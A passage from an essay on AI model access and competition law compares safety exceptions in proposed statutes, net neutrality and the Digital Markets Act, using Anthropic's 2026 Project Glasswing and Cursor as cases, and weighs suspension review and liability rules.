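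Slow enforcement is also more dangerous with AI models than with phone calls. Six months is a long time to let a carrier transmit scam calls, but each call usually does limited damage, while someone using a model like Astra could shut down a hospital in an afternoon. For harmful equipment, Part 68 let a phone company disconnect a device immediately if there was no time for a warning, but only temporarily. The company then had to promptly notify the customer, allow them to fix the fault, and explain their right to complain to the FCC.

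## Whether access rules can leave room for safety enforcement

A law that made Anthropic supply Cursor would need a safety exception, much as Part 68 needed its emergency rule. The exception would have to let Anthropic stop an attack without giving it an excuse to remove a competitor. Its wording matters, as do the burden of proof, how much warning the customer gets, and who makes the final decision.

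### The exceptions in the Vanderbilt draft

Ramzanali and Rajan's sample statute has three exceptions. The first lets a provider refuse to supply companies that a foreign adversary controls or that are on federal lists of sanctions targets and security risks. The draft takes its definition of control from the 2024 law aimed at TikTok, which covers companies at least 20% owned by people or firms from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Anthropic's ownership rule applies only above 50%, so the draft would let Anthropic tighten its policy towards those countries.

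The second exception protects a provider that complies in good faith with another law, a subpoena or a court order. If a court ordered Anthropic to suspend Cursor, Cursor couldn't sue Anthropic for discrimination.

The third exception is supposed to deal with abuse, but it contains what looks like a drafting error. All three exceptions follow the words "Nothing in this section shall be construed to require a covered entity to". That opening suits the first two, which keep the law from requiring a provider to supply a sanctioned company or obstruct a court order. The third continues "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, it means only that the law doesn't require a provider to fight abuse. It doesn't plainly permit a provider to refuse or suspend a customer to prevent abuse.

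Ramzanali and Rajan clearly intended to permit it. Elsewhere in their paper, they ask for exceptions for unlawful activity and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. A court might interpret the clause accordingly, and a provider could also argue that suspending an abuser isn't "unreasonable" discrimination. But a provider under attack shouldn't have to rely on either argument. Changing "require a covered entity to protect" to "prohibit a covered entity from protecting" would solve the problem.

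Even the corrected clause wouldn't mention uses that are lawful but dangerous. A chemistry student who asks out of curiosity how to make a nerve agent may be breaking no law and has no malicious purpose, but any responsible provider would want to refuse. OpenAI's ban on letting a model make high-stakes employment decisions without human review also covers some legal conduct. A provider could still forbid such uses to everyone, because equal treatment isn't discrimination. It would have a weaker case if it allowed a use for one customer but refused it to another because it trusted the second customer's safeguards less.

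The draft also has no burden of proof, notice period or deadline for reviewing a suspension. When Ramzanali and Wheeler restated the neutrality duty in May 2026, they didn't mention a safety exception.

### Tests from broadband and app stores

The FCC's 2015 net neutrality rules barred broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, except for "reasonable network management". The exception covered practices that had a mainly technical purpose and were tailored to it. A broadband company could slow its heaviest users during congestion, but it couldn't slow a video service for competing with its own television channels. Another clause expressly preserved reasonable efforts to deal with unlawful activity, and the Vanderbilt draft needs a similar one. The FCC repealed the rules and adopted similar ones in 2024, which a federal appeals court struck down in January 2025 because the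 agency lacked the authority to issue them, not because of how the exception was worded.

The tailoring requirement would work well for AI. If 12 of Cursor's million users are trying to write malicious software, Anthropic can block those 12 users' identifiers, so suspending all of Cursor would be hard to defend. The technical-purpose requirement is less suitable, because a broadband company can manage congestion without knowing what its customers are sending, but a model provider's safety decisions usually depend on what users send.

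Europe's Digital Markets Act has a stricter test. Apple, for example, has to let iPhone users install apps from outside its store. It may still stop those apps from endangering the phone's hardware or operating system, but only through measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate". Apple has to justify those measures, and it can't choose a harsh one if a milder one would work.

That exception protects the device, whereas a provider's safety rules mostly protect outsiders. When someone uses Claude to attack a hospital, Anthropic's computers are in no danger. The Act has a separate exemption for public health and public security, but the European Commission has to grant it, which can take three months except in urgent cases. Lawmakers who borrowed the test for AI would therefore have to extend it to cover harm to outsiders.

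An access rule that permits "necessary" suspensions would also have to define the word for rare disasters. If a gateway has a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling an attack that costs $10 billion, the expected damage is $10 million. The provider can't show that suspending the gateway is necessary in the ordinary sense, because the attack almost certainly won't happen. But the suspension may still prevent more expected damage than it causes, so the law should require reviewers to consider severity as well as likelihood.

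### Besanson's four duties

Besanson proposes four duties for providers that a regulator has designated. They must give rivals service about as good as their own applications get, with exceptions for abuse prevention, compliance tiers and volume discounts. If their assistants choose between tools on a user's behalf, they must keep records that an auditor can check. Their terms must be fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory, and they may not punish customers for also using competing providers.

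The first duty allows a small gap in quality, partly because audits are imprecise. Besanson suggests a tolerance of 0.10 to 0.15 but doesn't derive it from the economic model. This tolerance is far too large on the model's scale, because neither Google's gap nor OpenAI's could reach 0.10 even if their rivals got no service.

The fourth duty applies when a provider reserves its most capable model for selected customers. It has three conditions:

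- The provider publishes its reasons before the restriction takes effect.
- The selected group includes everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and the provider doesn't exclude competitors on commercial grounds.
- The provider publishes the technical conditions for a wider release and reviews them periodically.

A restriction that meets all three conditions is presumed lawful unless a challenger shows that it forecloses competition. That seems fair, since the provider has to explain the restriction before it benefits from the presumption.

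Besanson's underlying justification is that a restriction can benefit the public when it prevents more harm than it causes by weakening competition. Suppose an unrestricted release would cause 100 units of expected damage, and restricting it would cause 20 units of harm by weakening competition. The restriction is worthwhile if it prevents 60% of the damage but not if it prevents 10%. The three conditions don't measure that percentage, so a provider could meet all of them with a restriction that prevents almost no damage, perhaps because criminals can already get an equally capable model elsewhere.

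The table compares the four designs.

| Design | Grounds for refusing or restricting | Who has to justify it | Notice | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt draft | Foreign control or a federal listing, another law, and perhaps abuse | Not specified | Public policies on denying service, but no individual notice | Left open |
| Net neutrality rules | A mainly technical purpose, or unlawful activity | Could shift to the provider during a complaint | Public description of practices | The FCC |
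| Digital Markets Act | A strictly necessary and proportionate measure | The provider | Not specified in the exception | The European Commission, subject to the EU courts |
| Besanson's proposal | Abuse prevention, or the three conditions for restricted models | The provider, then its challenger | Published reasons before a restriction starts | An unnamed authority |

### Project Glasswing from April to December

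In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Besanson concluded that month that the programme met all three conditions and was restrictive enough to need them. Besanson multiplies the capability gap between the restricted and public models (0.25 to 0.40) by the share of customers excluded (0.95), which gives 0.24 to 0.38, above the threshold of 0.2. But a regulator would designate a provider only if the provider also scored above 0.5 for competing with its customers across several kinds of product. Besanson gives Anthropic's cybersecurity business 0.30, so the test wouldn't have bound Anthropic under the proposal's own criteria.

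Anthropic easily met the first condition. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported at launch that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had survived 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Attackers with the same model could have found such flaws before anyone fixed them.

The second condition is more doubtful. The launch group had 11 partners besides Anthropic, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Besanson counts Google and Microsoft as the competitors whose presence satisfies the condition, although the same paper describes Microsoft as having no foundation model of its own. OpenAI wasn't a launch partner, even though hundreds of millions of people depend on its software. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, said he would welcome OpenAI "in principle", according to Digital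 Today. Four of the launch partners, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, had also invested in Anthropic. The Vanderbilt draft forbids undue preference for a provider's investors, so a programme could pass Besanson's test and still be unlawful under that draft.

Admitting more competitors creates a different risk. In ProMarket's *Project Glasswing*, Madhavi Singh warns that the group could become a front for an illegal cartel. Members might also use the model to improve their commercial products and gain a head start over excluded firms. The article suggests that the companies ask the US Justice Department to review their plans. Those plans could limit what the companies share, how long their exclusive access lasts and what they use the model for.

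Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join, chosen because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible safety criterion, but it favours large organisations over small security companies with new ideas. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

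OpenAI offered its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to thousands of vetted defenders when Anthropic was supplying about 50 organisations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. OpenAI's model was worse at finding flaws, which may have justified the difference in access. But under a "strictly necessary" test, Anthropic would have had to explain why vetting thousands of users wouldn't have been safe enough.

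Anthropic also sells security software, and on August 21 it made Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, available in its Claude Security product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described the model as "coming soon" to partners' tools. Anthropic reasoned that a product is safer when its users receive only a finished result, such as a patch, and can't give the model instructions. That reasoning applies equally to a competitor's product with the same design. However, Anthropic may have needed time to check other companies' designs, and at least one partner didn't have to wait. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks* (2026) announced the same day that the company's security service would use Mythos 5.

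In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of its *Cyber Verification Program*, a larger scheme with published entry requirements. Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic aims to answer applications for the lowest level in two days and the middle level in two weeks. It reviews applications for the highest level with the US government. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the published rules include no independent appeal. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion".

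The new scheme is fairer than a private invitation, but it still gives Anthropic some advantages over its competitors. A company that builds security products on Claude needs Anthropic's approval for each one, and can't yet offer one that lets customers instruct the model freely. People who use Claude through another company's platform can apply for the lower two levels, but they have to create an Anthropic account and verify their identity with Anthropic. If Cursor took part, its security customers would have to identify themselves to Anthropic, whose Claude Code competes with Cursor.

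Anthropic partly met the third condition. In April, it said it wanted to release models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, but it set no measurable standard for them. On June 2, it said it did not have strong enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with protections against dangerous requests. Wider access came quickly, but nobody outside the company could have predicted the release from the published plan.

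By November, the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 were the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. Anthropic now restricts who may use the model with fewer safeguards. Some of the help the model can give with fewer safeguards, such as testing attacks on power grids, may never be safe to offer everyone. Besanson's third condition should therefore let a provider keep a restriction indefinitely if the provider regularly shows that the danger remains.

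### Four test cases

The next table shows how each design would apply to four cases if lawmakers copied the broadband and app store tests into a law on model access and extended them to cover harm to outsiders.

| Case | Vanderbilt draft | Besanson's proposal | Net neutrality test | Digital Markets Act test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival application lets users seek help with weapons | Suspension probably lawful, but not clearly | Lawful as abuse prevention | Lawful against the users, less clearly against the application | Lawful if blocking users isn't enough |
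| A competitor with a record of breaches buys a customer | Cut-off probably unlawful | Unlawful if the reasons are commercial | Unlawful | Unlawful if stricter terms would work |
| A gateway has anonymous users | Provider may require identification from everyone | Same | Unclear | Lawful for dangerous models |
| A customer wants a lawful use that the provider forbids | Provider may refuse if it refuses everyone | Same | Refusal probably unlawful | Refusal lawful only if strictly necessary |

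In the weapons case, the provider should first block the users involved. If the application has no user identifiers or keeps letting blocked users return, the provider has no milder option left and should be able to suspend the whole application. The provider must hold its own product to the same standard. If Claude Code received a similar number of dangerous requests and Anthropic only blocked individual users, suspending Cursor would be hard to justify.

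The second case resembles OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor after SpaceX bought it. None of the Vanderbilt exceptions covers a change of owner, unless the buyer is an adversary or on a federal list. Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. OpenAI could argue that a customer whose owner has broken contracts isn't "similarly situated" to one with a clean record, and a past breach is relevant evidence. But OpenAI later accepted stricter terms instead of a cut-off, though SpaceX might not have agreed to them without that threat. A good rule would let a provider demand stricter terms after a takeover and refuse service if the new owner rejected them, and a reviewer would decide whether the terms were reasonable.

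Whether the anonymous gateway must check users' identities should again depend on how dangerous its models are, since requiring checks for every model would exclude people with good reasons for anonymity, such as dissidents. Anonymity alone isn't an emergency either, so the provider could give the gateway a month to add the checks.

In the last case, the outcome depends on which law legislators copy. Anthropic's security programme bans denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it fails, at every level of access. A company that tests its clients' systems this way with their permission is acting lawfully. Under a rule modelled on net neutrality, Anthropic would probably have to serve that company, because net neutrality protects all lawful traffic. Under the two AI proposals, Anthropic could keep the ban if it applied to everyone. That is the better result, because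 criminal law changes slowly and legislators haven't considered most of what a new model can do. But the provider should have to publish such bans in advance, and a reviewer should be able to strike down any ban that mostly hurts the provider's competitors.

### Who may suspend a customer at once

The provider usually sees an attack first, so it should be able to suspend a customer's access without asking permission. It should have to record its evidence at the time and, unless a warning would help the attacker, tell the customer what to fix. A body that doesn't compete with the customer should then review the suspension within days.

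The length of the review matters because a suspended competitor may lose much of its business before it wins its appeal. If a coding application lost 2% of its remaining users each day, it would lose about 6% of them in three days and about 45% in thirty. The suspension could therefore end automatically after, say, three working days unless the provider convinced the reviewer to extend it. For an extension, the provider would need to show that the danger was real, that a milder measure wouldn't work, and that it treated its own product the same way. The reviewer could examine users' private requests in confidence, so the provider wouldn't have to publish them.

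Giving the decision to a government doesn't guarantee fairness. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not give specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and said this method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

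Later that month, OpenAI released an updated cybersecurity model that scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) couldn't establish why OpenAI could go ahead while Anthropic remained under export controls. One test score doesn't prove that the two models were equally dangerous, but the government gave no explanation that outsiders could assess. The government then cleared more than 100 US companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers.

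Anthropic responded to the June order by calling for a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Cursor could reasonably ask Anthropic for the same protection. The reviewer, whether a regulator or a specialist tribunal, should have to give reasons too, and either side should be able to appeal to a court.

### Who pays for harm under compelled access

Neither the Vanderbilt draft nor Besanson's proposal settles who is liable if a customer that the provider was required to supply causes a disaster. The answer affects how providers will use any safety exception.

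As an invented example, suppose a law requires a provider to supply a gateway, and the provider earns 100 a year from doing so. The gateway's users have a 1% chance each year of causing an attack that does 20,000 in damage, so the expected damage is 200 a year. The provider can halve that risk by spending 20 on screening.

| Liability rule | Does the provider screen? | Provider's average result | Average damage left with the victims |
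|---|---|---|---|
| The provider pays for all harm | Yes | −20 | 0 |
| The provider pays for no harm | No | 100 | 200 |
| The provider pays only if it failed to screen | Yes | 80 | 100 |
| The same, and the gateway insures against the remaining harm | Yes | 80 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the provider loses money on a customer it can't refuse, so it will look for any reason to use the safety exception, or will raise its prices for all gateways. The second rule resembles the protection that phone companies have had as common carriers. It removes the provider's motive for excluding the gateway, but also its motive for preventing attacks.

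The third rule makes screening worthwhile but leaves victims to bear half of the original expected damage. Compulsory insurance would cover that half too. The gateway would pay a premium of at least 100 a year, and if it couldn't afford that, its service would probably be costing society more than it was worth. Its insurer would also have a reason to check how it identifies its users, and would gain nothing by taking them as customers. But no insurer could cover the worst attacks, so the most dangerous models would still need strict limits on who can use them.

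A provider's liability should also match its power to act. If Anthropic had good evidence that Cursor's users were planning an attack and could lawfully have suspended them but did nothing, it should share responsibility for the damage. If Anthropic suspended Cursor and the reviewer ordered it to restore access, Anthropic shouldn't be liable for damage caused by obeying the order. Cursor would then be liable for any failure in the checks it had promised, and Anthropic would remain liable for defects in Claude.

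Wrongful suspensions also need a penalty, because a provider liable only for acting too late will suspend too readily. A law could keep the damages cap found in today's contracts for honest mistakes that the provider documented and quickly corrected, but require full compensation if the provider invented the evidence or ignored the same conduct in its own product.

If Congress imposed an access duty and left liability to the courts, providers might wait years to learn whether liability for a customer they weren't allowed to refuse could bankrupt them. In the meantime, a provider's safest course would be to interpret the safety exception as broadly as it could, or to use its most capable models only for its own products.
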